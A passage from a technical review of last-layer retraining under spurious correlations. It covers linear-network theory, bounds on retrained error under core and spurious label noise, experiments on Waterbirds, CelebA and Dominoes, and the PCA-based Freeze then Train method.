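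s²η_core⁴ / (s²η_spu² + η_core⁴)

| s² = 1 | Noise variances (0.1, 0.4) | Noise variances (0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before retraining (core, background) | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| Best multiplier c | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Weights after retraining (core, background) | 0.98, 0.24 | 0.38, 1.54 |
| Test error before retraining | 0.156 | 1.104 |
| Test error after retraining | 0.124 | 1.015 |
| Best possible test error | 0.1 | 0.4 |
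| Error after retraining, relative to the best | 1.24 | 2.54 |

With high core noise, retraining recovers only 38% of the core signal and nearly doubles the weight on the background, even though the background is useless in the retraining data. Full recovery would need c = 5, which would raise the background weight to 4 and the test error to 2.0, compared with 1.4 for always predicting zero.

A stronger signal makes retraining more useful. With s² = 10 and high core noise, retraining reduces the error from 6.864 to 1.78, because the lost signal now contributes much more error than the added noise. However, the retrained error is 4.45 times the best possible error, up from 2.54 times with the weaker signal.

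The retrained error also depends on when ERM stops. If ERM stopped while the feature still pointed along the initial direction, the retrained error would be 0.43 with low core noise and 0.56 with high core noise. Training to the end lowers the error to 0.124 when core noise is low but raises it to 1.015 when core noise is high, so in the high-noise case the later part of training makes the representation worse for retraining.

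None of this applies if the retraining data still have the original correlation. ERM has already found the best b for such data, so with unlimited examples a new fit would return the same predictor. Hill and colleagues report a similar pattern in deep networks, where retraining helped significantly only if the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data.

### An upper bound on the retrained error

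Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues covers the case where core noise is smaller than spurious noise. It assumes unlimited training data, squared loss, gradient flow from a standard random start, and combined weights v whose length never falls below some positive constant c₀. At any training time t, the best retrained error is then at most

(1 + η_core²/η_spu²) × the optimum + a term of order 1/t

The optimum is the error from using x₁β alone. The ratio of the noise variances accounts for the error added by the background noise that comes with the core signal, and the last term accounts for unfinished training. Since the core noise has the smaller variance, the bound in the limit is less than twice the optimum.

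The proof rests on a simple rescaling. Let q = γ·W₂b be the fraction of the label that the trained network takes from the background, where W₁ and W₂ are the rows of W that act on the core and spurious inputs. On training data, the network's error is

x₁W₁b − (1 − q)y + ε_spu W₂b

Dividing b by 1 − q turns this into exactly the error that the rescaled network makes on test data. The best retrained error is therefore at most

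training error / (1 − q)²

As training proceeds, the training error approaches η_core²η_spu²/(η_core² + η_spu²), and 1 − q approaches α. Dividing the first limit by α² gives the bound.

To show that training gets there, the proof uses the fixed difference WᵀW − bbᵀ. As long as v is longer than c₀, the squared length of b is at least √(c₀² + 1) − 1, so the updates to W can't die out early. The same facts imply faster convergence than the theorem gives. If h is the smallest eigenvalue of the input covariance, the excess training loss L satisfies

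dL/dt ≤ −2|b|²hL

so it falls at least exponentially. The assumption about v is harder to check in advance. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) offers an alternative that depends only on the starting weights: convergence is certain if the two layers start out sufficiently unequal.

The rescaling in the proof recovers the full core signal (p = 1), slightly more than the best retrained predictor recovers. The theorem's bound is therefore slightly loose in the example with low core noise, at 1.25 times the optimum when the exact value is 1.24 times. The limiting bound also holds when core noise is larger, because the proof requires only α > 0, but it is much less useful there. With high core noise, it allows five times the optimum.

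### A lower bound when core noise is larger

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, η_core > η_spu, and gives a limit that retraining can't beat. It adds the assumption that W₁ has *full column rank* at the end of training, which means that any nonzero b puts some weight on the core inputs. Let κ be the smallest core weight, |W₁b|, that a last layer of length one can produce, and let ℓ be the smallest variance of the core inputs in any direction. In this notation, the retrained error divided by the optimum is at least

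1 + (η_core²/2η_spu²) × min(1, κ²ℓ/(2η_spu²))

The first factor is half the noise ratio from Theorem 1. The second accounts for how much the other features can cancel the background.

ERM ends with W₁b = αβ. Under full column rank, b/α is the only last layer that gives the core signal its full weight, and it also gives the background a weight of (1 − α)/α. Other features can cancel some of that background, but only by adding unwanted core inputs to the prediction. Those additions do little harm if the core inputs hardly vary in some direction, which makes ℓ small, or if some last layer adds background weight with almost no core weight, which makes κ small. The guaranteed excess shrinks in both cases.

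The proof makes this exact. If Σ is the covariance of the core inputs, the best retrained error divided by the optimum equals

1 + (η_core²/η_spu²)Q

Q = γᵀ(I + η_spu²W₂(W₁ᵀΣW₁)⁻¹W₂ᵀ)⁻¹γ

Q lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the other features can cancel more of the background. With one feature, it equals the share p from the worked case, and the formula gives the same 2.54. For the general bound, Ye and colleagues use the fixed difference between the layers to show that the squared size of W₂ stays below 2, which limits how small Q can get. They assume that W starts with a norm of at most 1, but the Xavier scheme they name typically gives about 1.4 or more. The constants should therefore be a little weaker, though the form of the bound doesn't change.

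The comparison below uses one feature and layers that start small and balanced. All entries are multiples of the best possible error.

| Case | Theorem 2 (lower) | Exact | Theorem 1 formula (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variances (0.1, 0.4), s² = 1 | Does not apply | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Noise variances (0.4, 0.1), s² = 1 | 1.49 | 2.54 | 5 |
| Noise variances (0.4, 0.1), s² = 10 | 3 | 4.45 | 5 |

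Ye and colleagues conclude that the error can be η_core²/η_spu² times larger than the optimum. That is about right when the signal is strong, but the ratio can't keep growing as the spurious noise goes to zero, because the retrained predictor can always output zero, so the excess error never exceeds s². In that limit the exact ratio approaches 1 + s²/η_core², and κ shrinks along with α, so the theorem's bound also levels off.

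### Other shifts and other losses

In this model, the background loses most of its variance at test along with its relation to the label, whereas Waterbirds test images still have full water and land backgrounds. The Waterbirds case can be represented by a test background that keeps its training variance, s² + η_core² + η_spu², but is independent of the label. For s² = 1, this variance is 1.5, and the errors after retraining rise from 0.124 to 0.186 with low core noise and from 1.015 to 1.36 with high core noise. With high core noise, retraining is then barely better than always predicting zero.

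The rank-one updates don't depend on squared loss. With logistic loss the network still has one output, so all features move in the same direction. But retraining the last layer on a single feature has a different effect than with squared loss. If retraining multiplies the classifier's score by a positive number, it changes the classifier's confidence but not its predicted classes.

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST is an extreme example. Suppose the network's only feature is the score learned from the pooled training sets, with weights of 1.10 on the digit and 1.73 on colour, and colour is unrelated to the label in the retraining data. By symmetry, logistic regression leaves the threshold at zero, so colour still decides every prediction and accuracy is 50%. Moving the threshold by hand could raise this to 62.5%, compared with 75% for the digit alone. In the other setting of Kamath and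 colleagues, the digit already decides every prediction, so retraining has no lost accuracy to recover.

### How wide the representation must be

With unlimited retraining data, adding features cannot raise the error. A multiple of the old b always reproduces the trained mixture, so the one-feature error is an upper limit for any width. How far the error falls below that limit depends on the other directions in W, which come from the starting weights.

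Ye and colleagues assume that the representation is much narrower than the input, m ≪ d, and write that full column rank almost surely holds when m < d. But W₁ has only d₁ rows, one for each core input, so its columns can be independent only if m ≤ d₁. If 20 of 100 inputs are core and the other 80 are background, Theorem 2 covers only representations with at most 20 features.

Above d₁ features, some last layers put weight on the background and none on the core. Retraining can use them to subtract background from the mixture without disturbing the core signal. Once m exceeds d, a network with random starting weights keeps every input direction throughout training. This follows from the fixed difference between the layers, which gives

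W(t)ᵀW(t) = W(0)ᵀW(0) − b(0)b(0)ᵀ + b(t)b(t)ᵀ

The rank of W equals the number of positive eigenvalues of the right-hand side. W(0)ᵀW(0) has d positive eigenvalues. Subtracting b(0)b(0)ᵀ still leaves d of them if b(0) lies outside the row space of W(0), as a random b(0) almost surely does when m is larger than d. Adding b(t)b(t)ᵀ can't lower any eigenvalue. W therefore always has rank d, so some b gives exactly (β, 0). With unlimited data, retraining the last layer achieves the optimal test error, however large the core noise was in training.

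Between these extremes, the gain grows gradually with the number of features. If the extra features point in random directions and all d test inputs have the same variance, a representation with m features removes on average a fraction (m − 1)/(d − 1) of the one-feature excess. With 10 features and 100 inputs, that is about 9%.

A network could do better by using one feature for the bird and another for the background. Linear training doesn't separate them, because it moves both features in the same direction, along g. Kunin and colleagues point out that this changes in networks with piecewise linear activations, where each hidden unit responds to only some examples, so different units learn from different errors. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that trained image networks separate into core and spurious neurons, and that last-layer retraining reduces the weights on the spurious ones. For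 networks like these, modeling the features as a single inseparable mixture underestimates what retraining can recover.

When the training inputs don't span the input space, training also preserves W's effect on every direction perpendicular to all of them, because g is a combination of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues prove that when W starts out with good pretrained features, fitting b alone can then give lower error outside the training distribution than training both layers. Training both layers adjusts the features along the directions in the training set and fits b to the adjusted features, but the features along the other directions keep their old scale and no longer match b.

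Their remedy is to fit b first and then train both layers. The errors are already small when W starts training, so g is small and W hardly moves. On ten benchmarks with distribution shift, accuracy on the shifted data averaged about 10 percentage points higher than with training both layers from the start. In the model of Ye and colleagues with m > d, fitting b first would already reach the least-squares weights, so W would never change and later retraining could use all of its original directions.

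### When the core direction is present but weak

A wide network that starts with small weights contains every direction, but training enlarges only the mixture and leaves the rest about as small as they were. Unpenalised retraining on unlimited data can compensate for their small size with large entries in b, but a ridge penalty discourages such entries.

This numerical example uses the case with high core noise and s² = 1. The representation has the mixture (0.2, 0.8) at size 0.91, the size produced by balanced training, and the perpendicular direction at a smaller or larger size. Retraining uses unlimited data and minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty of 0.01|b|².

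| Size of the perpendicular direction | Core weight | Background weight | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 1.01 |

When the second direction has size 0.01, the penalty makes the error about the same as if that direction were missing. All three rows would have an error of 0.4 without the penalty. Whitening would also remove the difference in size, provided there are enough examples to estimate the small variance.

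Weak core directions seem to be common in nonlinear networks too. According to *Representation biases* (2025), the features a network learns first tend to dominate its representation, and simple features usually come first. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that, in experiments, an easy feature suppressed a hard one, and even nonlinear decoders fitted to 2,048 examples couldn't recover the hard feature. A decoder's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, but in practice the hard feature would be just as difficult to recover by retraining the last layer.

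Without a penalty, the sizes of the directions stop mattering and their number becomes the problem. For Gaussian inputs, least squares on n retraining examples with d independent directions has an average test error of

η_core²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

Retraining on a single mixed feature fits only one weight, so a small retraining set adds little error. With d = 800 and high core noise, the full set of directions gives a lower error than the single mixture only above about 1,320 retraining examples. With low core noise, the mixture is close to the optimum, and the threshold is about 4,080 examples. Extra label noise in the retraining set adds to η_core² in the estimation term. If it doubles the noise variance in the high-noise case, the threshold rises from about 1,320 to about 1,840.

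Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the corresponding result for classification with squared loss. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in every direction and centres at distance r on either side of zero. When the classes are equally common and there are δ features per retraining example, the error rate approaches the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

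r²√(1 − δ) / √(r² + δ)

For r = 2, this is 2.3% with unlimited data, 4.0% at δ = 0.2, 9.1% at δ = 0.5 and 28% at δ = 0.9.

Their formulas also give the increase in error from discarding data to balance the classes, as Deep Feature Reweighting does with groups. If one class makes up 20% of the retraining set and δ = 0.2, equalising the classes leaves 40% of the examples and raises δ to 0.5, for an error rate of 9.1%. Keeping all the examples and giving the rare class a weight of 7 lowers the error rate to 5.5% in both classes. This weight is larger than the 4:1 ratio of class sizes because a small sample needs a stronger correction.

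Balancing by group also requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, show that errors in these group annotations reduce the benefit of both discarding and reweighting. With only 5% of the annotations wrong, their own method, which retrains the last layer without them, did better on several public datasets than the leading methods that use them.

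## Whether neural networks follow the linear prediction

The linear theory of last-layer retraining grew out of an experimental finding by Kirichenko and colleagues. After ordinary ERM training, they retrained the last layer on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. On four benchmarks, the results were close to those of group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, whereas retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

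| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | After retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Retraining lowered average accuracy by four to five percentage points on every benchmark except MultiNLI, where it fell by less than one.

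The Waterbirds validation data contain only 133 waterbirds on each background, so a balanced set has 532 images. That is fewer than the network's 2,048 features, so unpenalised least squares would have no unique solution. Kirichenko and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and averaged the weights from ten random balanced subsets. Examples that the network had already trained on worked less well than held-out ones. The theory with unlimited data does not predict this difference, because it has no memorised examples.

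They also tested whether the networks could recognise birds without the background. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation got 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the birds stood on plain grey. A network trained with no mismatched images got 38.4% and 94.0% on the same two tests. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, so the spurious correlation had only slightly reduced the networks' ability to recognise birds. The networks' class scores were also close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which is how a linear predictor with separate bird and background weights behaves.

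These results fit the linear theory, but Waterbirds has almost no core noise, so they test only the easy case, where the theory predicts that retraining works well. The theory's more surprising prediction is that retraining gets worse as core noise rises, and testing this on the standard benchmarks would require adding label errors.

### How much comes from pretraining

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. They may therefore have been able to recognise birds before they saw any Waterbirds images, in which case ERM only had to preserve that ability.

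Kirichenko and colleagues partly answer this objection by training networks from random starting weights on Dominoes, a set of images in which one half shows a digit (the spurious feature) and the other half shows the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained last layer could classify the core half almost as accurately as a network trained without the spurious digits. When the digit always matched the label, the original networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still recovered the core feature if that half showed clothing or other digits, but worked much less well if it showed cars and trucks. ERM can therefore learn a core feature without pretraining, but a spurious feature that is simple enough and always predicts the label can keep it from learning a core feature that is harder to learn.

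*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared the representations that different training methods produce. It used six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, which look quite unlike ImageNet photographs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Retraining each network's last layer on balanced data changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. With retrained last layers, the methods designed for robustness beat ERM by at most one or two points on every dataset, so their original advantage came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features.

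The choice of pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and that strong regularisation helped little on most datasets. With a newer pretrained network, plain ERM followed by retraining reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

Retraining has clearer limits when the network has learned the desired feature only weakly. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

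### Adding noise to Dominoes

Ye and colleagues tested the predicted effect of noise. They retrained the last layer of a pretrained network twice, once before ERM training on the dataset and once after. The difference in accuracy shows whether ERM training improved or damaged the representation. The labels for both training and retraining contained errors, but the test labels were clean.

In Dominoes, the photographs' and the digits' labels were flipped separately, so the core and spurious errors are independent given the recorded label, as in the linear model. With 20% core noise and 5% spurious noise, for example, the log-odds are 1.39 for the photograph and 2.94 for the digit, so a classifier that adds the log-odds predicts the digit's label when the two disagree.

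The effect of ERM training ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12 across the 25 combinations of noise levels. Training helped when core noise was below spurious noise and hurt when it was above. The benefit shrank as the digits became more reliable at any fixed level of core noise, and as the photographs' labels became less reliable at any fixed level of spurious noise.

The comparisons at fixed core noise are the most informative because they vary the digits' reliability without changing the number of mislabelled photographs. Each network trained for 200 passes over only 10,000 images, and memorising wrong labels could damage its representation. Competition between the two features can explain why more reliable digits made training less useful, but memorisation of those labels alone can't.

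The theory is less successful at explaining why training switched from helping to harming near equal noise. The two theorems of Ye and colleagues compare the retrained error with the best possible error, not with the error of a pretrained network. A better starting network would leave less room for improvement, so training would start to do harm at a lower level of core noise. The linear weights are equal when the noise levels are equal, but the theorems do not imply that the experimental boundary must be there too.

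### Adding noise to Waterbirds and CelebA

Ye and colleagues applied the balanced label flips described earlier to Waterbirds and CelebA. These flips leave the agreement between label and spurious feature unchanged (95% on Waterbirds). On Waterbirds, ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points at 0% core noise but lowered it by 5.5 points at 10%. Training already lowered it at 6% core noise, just above the spurious noise of 5%.

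This procedure has a stronger effect on the linear weights than independent core noise of the same amount. To see why, code the bird, background and label as ±1 and suppose the classes are equally common. The images themselves never change, so the bird and the background always agree in 95% of them, which gives an average product of 0.9. The background and the label also have an average product of 0.9. Only the average product of bird and label falls, to 1 − 2η for core noise η. The least-squares weights therefore solve

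w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1 − 2η

0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

where w₁ is the weight on the bird and w₂ the weight on the background. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Ye and colleagues measured after ERM training and retraining.

| Core noise | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Worst-group accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 95.0 |
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 93.6 |
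| 4% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 92.8 |
| 6% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 90.8 |
| 8% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 88.5 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.95 | 87.6 |

The two weights are equal at exactly 5% core noise, close to the level where training began to do harm. At 10%, the bird gets a slightly negative weight, because the recorded label matches the background whenever bird and background disagree. If the errors were independent, the weights at 10% core noise would be 0.32 and 0.67, as in the earlier example. The 5.5-point loss is therefore probably larger than it would be with the same amount of independent core noise.

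But the network loses far less than a single-feature linear network would. With weights of −0.05 and 0.95, a representation containing only the trained mixture would hold almost no information about the bird, and a new last layer could not recover that information. The real network still got 87.6%. Most likely its representation kept many directions from pretraining, as wide linear networks keep directions from their starting weights. The linear theory thus predicts the direction of the effect in real networks, but its simplest version greatly overstates the size.

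The same figures show how much pretraining contributes. Subtracting the changes from the accuracies after training gives about 93% for the pretrained network, both with clean labels and with 10% core noise. So errors in the retraining labels did almost no harm, and practically the whole decline came from ERM training. With clean labels, training on Waterbirds added less than two points to what the pretrained network could already do. (Ye and colleagues form groups only by background, because the recorded labels may be wrong, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 92.9% of Kirichenko and colleagues.)

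On CelebA, the gain from training fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 but never became a loss. Hair colour would have a weight of only 0.07 at 10% core noise, and gender 0.82, by the same least-squares calculation. The effect may be mild partly because ImageNet pretraining prepares a network less well for hair colour than for birds, so training helps even when the labels are noisy.

The design of the test is probably another reason. Ye and colleagues balanced the retraining data by gender alone, with as many men as women. In the validation data, about 98% of the men are not blond and about 85% of the women are blond, so gender still predicts hair colour well in the balanced sample. Their worst-group accuracy is also the lower of the accuracy on all men and the accuracy on all women. A classifier that used only gender would be right on 98% of the men and 82% of the women in the test set. Relying on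 gender therefore lowers worst-group accuracy much less in this test than when researchers report accuracy on blond men separately. The CelebA result agrees with the predicted trend but is weak evidence about how well the network retains the core feature.

### Networks that can represent nonlinear features

In the linear model, signal strength doesn't affect the final weights, and the model always ends up relying on the core feature rather than the spurious one if the core feature has no noise. Theories of nonlinear networks show that other factors also matter, especially when training time is limited. The three theories below don't involve label errors, so they don't test core noise in the form that Ye and colleagues assume.

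Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, study a two-layer network in which each input is a core vector plus a spurious vector plus random noise. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to

|v_core|² × n_class/n

and the spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to

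|v_spu|² × (n_same − n_other)/n

Here v_core and v_spu are the two feature vectors, n is the number of training examples, and n_class is the number in the class. The counts n_same and n_other are the numbers of examples with that spurious feature inside and outside the class. With two equal classes and 95% agreement, n_class/n is 0.5 and (n_same − n_other)/n is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. The background is therefore learned faster if its squared length exceeds the core feature's by more than about 11%. Which feature is learned faster at this stage depends on correlation strength and feature size.

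Noise becomes decisive slightly later, when the approximately linear model has converged. Yang and colleagues define a feature's *noise-to-signal ratio* R as the standard deviation of its noise divided by its length. For majority examples, where a perfect output would be 1 or −1, they prove that the core feature contributes at most about

√2 × R_spu/R_core

The theorem requires balanced classes and a minority share that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With R_core = 1 and R_spu = 0.1, its bound is 0.14. Least squares with two features and a perfect correlation gives a contribution of only about 0.01, because the contribution depends on the squares of the two ratios. The theorem agrees with the linear prediction that the less noisy feature dominates, though here the noise is in the core feature, as with illegible digits, rather than in the label. This agreement isn't independent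 evidence, because the proof relies on the network still being nearly linear.

Their experiments show the same early preference in real networks. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST with 99.5% agreement between colour and label, the output depended almost entirely on colour until the second pass through the data, and ordinary ERM ended with 0% worst-group accuracy. In a subset of ImageNet, a network trained from scratch learned to associate green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects.

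*Complexity Matters* isolates the effect of simplicity. Qiu, Kuang and Goel build inputs from random signs, +1 or −1. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten signs and always equals the label, while the spurious feature is the product of four others and equals the label 90% of the time. Products of more signs are harder for a network to learn. The network trains on fresh examples throughout, so it can't memorise a fixed set.

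The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one delayed learning. Correlation strength had little effect up to a threshold, after which training time rose sharply. But even at 99% agreement, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, as the linear formula predicts for a core feature without noise. In these experiments, simplicity and correlation therefore determine how long the spurious feature dominates, but not which feature the network finally relies on.

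The network also kept its spurious neurons after it had learned the core feature, and their last-layer weights stayed about the same. With *staircase functions*, whose simple parts help a network learn the harder ones, it learned both features at the same time. Methods that rely on stopping training when the network has learned only the spurious feature can therefore fail.

### A proof for a core feature that no linear model can use

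In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a stronger result about simplicity. Each input is a row of d signs, and the label is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of the first two, −x₁x₂, which is positive when they differ. The third sign, x₃, equals the label except in a minority share λ of the examples. The other signs are random, and every label is correct.

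A linear predictor can't use this core feature, which is the XOR of x₁ and x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are each uncorrelated with the label, least squares gives them no weight and gives x₃ a weight of 1 − 2λ. The linear theory predicts no spurious weight when core noise is zero, but only because it assumes that the core feature is itself an input to the model.

A two-layer nonlinear network can learn XOR, and with no spurious feature it needs a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to d. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that this amount of data isn't enough when the spurious correlation is extreme. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The proof follows the network through three stages:

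1. Each neuron's weight on x₃ quickly takes the same sign as the neuron's weight in the last layer.
2. The weights on x₃ then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at the same percentage rate, but they receive a much smaller initial push, by a factor of roughly √d.
3. The network becomes confident on the majority, which removes most of the pressure to learn XOR.

The third stage depends on the logistic loss. An example with margin γ affects the update in proportion to 1/(1 + e^γ), which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Minority examples still have large losses, but there are too few of them to change the result. In this extreme case, the XOR weights stay near their small random starting values, so a new last layer would be trained on features little better than random ones.

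The theorem requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d. With a fixed share, an idealised version with one neuron behaves differently. The spurious feature's margin stops growing at

ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is the log-odds weight that logistic loss gives to a single binary clue. The minority examples then keep pushing the network towards XOR, and the time until the core weight overtakes the spurious one is approximately

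ln(√γ*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*)

where γ* is the log-odds above and w₀ is the core weight at the start of this stage. For w₀ = 0.01, this gives about 13 units of time for a 10% minority, 59 for a 1% minority and 404 for a 0.1% minority, where one unit is the number of steps times the learning rate.

These times come from a simplified calculation, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the proof for a full network open. In simulations with a large enough minority, several neurons learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps. The network then split into neurons for XOR and neurons for x₃, and the minority margins became positive. Retraining the last layer can work well on a network that separates the two features. The favourable and unfavourable XOR cases for retraining therefore differ in correlation strength, and neither has label noise.

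### Why retraining improves the worst group

Hill and colleagues examined a report that retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. The linear theory predicts no change in this case when data are unlimited.

Their first explanation involved *neural collapse*, in which long training brings the representations of all training examples in a class close to a single point. Majority examples would largely determine that point and so bias the original last layer. Held-out examples don't collapse this way, so a new last layer could respond to differences within each class. Gradient descent would then move it towards the classifier with the largest margin, which some theory links to better worst-group accuracy.

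The evidence didn't support either part of this explanation. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. The retrained last layer was still far from the largest-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Across random seeds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out data and its test accuracy was about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

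They favour the simpler explanation mentioned earlier, that the held-out data has better group balance. To test it, they varied the size of the minority from 5% to 100% of the majority, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. When the held-out set was less balanced than the training set, retraining reduced worst-group accuracy. The accuracy after retraining was close to that of a network trained from the start at the held-out set's balance. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the correlation between these two accuracies was above 0.9.

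Better balance also explains much of the original puzzle. The earlier study took its held-out Waterbirds images from the validation set, where backgrounds are evenly split. On CelebA and CivilComments, it balanced the classes by repeatedly sampling the rarer class. This harms ERM on these datasets, so retraining had an unusually weak network to improve on. MultiNLI is a partial exception, because its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

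Hill and colleagues didn't vary label noise, and their results don't imply that balanced data can repair every representation. In the Waterbirds experiment of Ye and colleagues, the retraining images had evenly split backgrounds at every noise level, but accuracy after retraining was still lower when the ERM training had high core noise.

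## Freezing unsupervised features before training on labels

ERM training on Waterbirds with 10% core noise left the network with a worse representation than it started with. As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose Freeze then Train (FTT), an algorithm that learns some features without labels and freezes them before training on the labels. They argue that a different training loss is unlikely to solve the problem, because any method that selects features by how well they predict the training labels tends to favour the less noisy feature, and one can't tell from the training data which relations will disappear at test.

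FTT chooses its label-free features with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. It has four steps:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained network with m features, and use PCA to find the pm directions along which those features vary most. The fraction p is the only new setting.
2. Freeze these pm features, along with the copy of the network that computes them.
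3. Take a second copy of the pretrained network, give it (1 − p)m outputs, and put one linear layer on top of all m features. Train the second copy and the linear layer with ERM.
4. Retrain the last layer on data from the test setting.

At p = 0, the method is ordinary ERM followed by last-layer retraining. At p = 1, it uses labels only to train the last layer. Ye and colleagues use p = 0.25 in their main comparisons, which means freezing 512 features in a network with 2,048. The second copy doubles the size of the network, but the number of trained parameters stays about the same, and they found no increase in time or memory per training pass.

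### Combining frozen and trained features

Their Theorem 3 applies to the two-layer linear network, where PCA acts directly on the inputs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the core inputs, and let k be the number of its leading principal directions needed to contain β, the core direction that determines the label. The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions of unlimited data, gradient flow and a strong core signal, and adds three conditions:

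- FTT freezes more than k features, so p > k/m.
- The trained features' contribution to the combined weights never shrinks below some positive length.
- η_core² ≠ η_spu² βᵀ(Σ − η_spu²I)⁻¹Σβ.

After training for time t, the lowest error that retraining can reach is then at most the optimal error plus a term of order 1/t. The ratio of core to spurious noise, which restricts retraining after plain ERM, no longer appears in the limit of large t.

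In the earlier scalar example, the core signal has variance 1 and the noise variances are either (0.1, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.1). The covariance matrix of the inputs depends only on the sum of the two noise variances, so PCA gives the same leading direction in both cases, (1, 1.28), with the core weight first. ERM instead ends at (0.8, 0.2) when core noise is low and at (0.2, 0.8) when it is high.

Neither direction is free of background, but retraining can subtract one from the other. With high core noise, the combination is, up to rounding,

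1.47 × (1, 1.28) − 2.36 × (0.2, 0.8) = (1, 0)

| Features available for retraining | Test error, low core noise | Test error, high core noise |
|---|---|---|
| Leading principal direction | 0.496 | 0.541 |
| ERM mixture | 0.124 | 1.015 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both errors in the last row are the best possible.

The third condition excludes the case where PCA and ERM find the same direction, which would make the second feature redundant. With a single core direction of variance s², the condition is η_core² ≠ s²η_spu²/(s² − η_spu²). In the example, the two directions coincide at noise variances of about (0.28, 0.22). An exact coincidence is improbable, but nearly identical directions are also a problem. At (0.3, 0.2), retraining requires weights of 6.8 and −14.6, and the proof's coefficient on the 1/t term is almost 40 times as large as at (0.4, 0.1). A small retraining set or a ridge penalty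 would make such weights hard to reach.

### Why the core signal needs high variance

PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so the frozen features contain the core signal only if it lies among the leading directions. The proof sorts the principal directions of the inputs into three groups:

- Background directions unrelated to the label, each with variance η_spu².
- Core directions outside the leading k, which don't affect the label.
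- k + 1 directions that combine the leading core directions with γ, the background direction that follows the label.

At least k directions in the last group have more variance than any direction in the other two groups, so PCA picks them first. These directions span all but one dimension of the last group's space, so their span must contain some vector (β, c₁γ), which is the complete core signal plus some background. In the example, c₁ is 1.28.

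Now suppose that the core direction related to the label has variance 0.5, while ten other core directions have variance 2. With the same noise variances as before, the first principal direction to include any signal about the label has variance 1.31 and ranks eleventh. If FTT freezes only five features, none of them contains that signal, and FTT has no advantage over ERM.

Ye and colleagues remark that PCA features alone can't reach the optimum either, which is true of the leading k directions. But the theorem requires more than k, and one more can be enough. Suppose the background also has coordinates that contain only noise. With high core noise, the second combined direction in the scalar example has variance 0.22 and the pure-noise directions have 0.1, so PCA picks the combined direction next. Two frozen features then contain all the information needed for retraining. PCA alone can therefore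 succeed when core noise is high, which is when ERM does badly. With low core noise, the pure-noise directions have variance 0.4, so PCA picks them before the second combined direction.

Freezing could also help wide networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In these networks, ERM leaves the directions outside the mixture too small for penalised retraining to use, whereas frozen features keep their size. In the earlier penalised example, combining a mixture of size 0.91 with a leading principal direction of size 1 would give a test error of 0.42, compared with 1.01 when the second direction had size 0.01.

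### Results on Waterbirds

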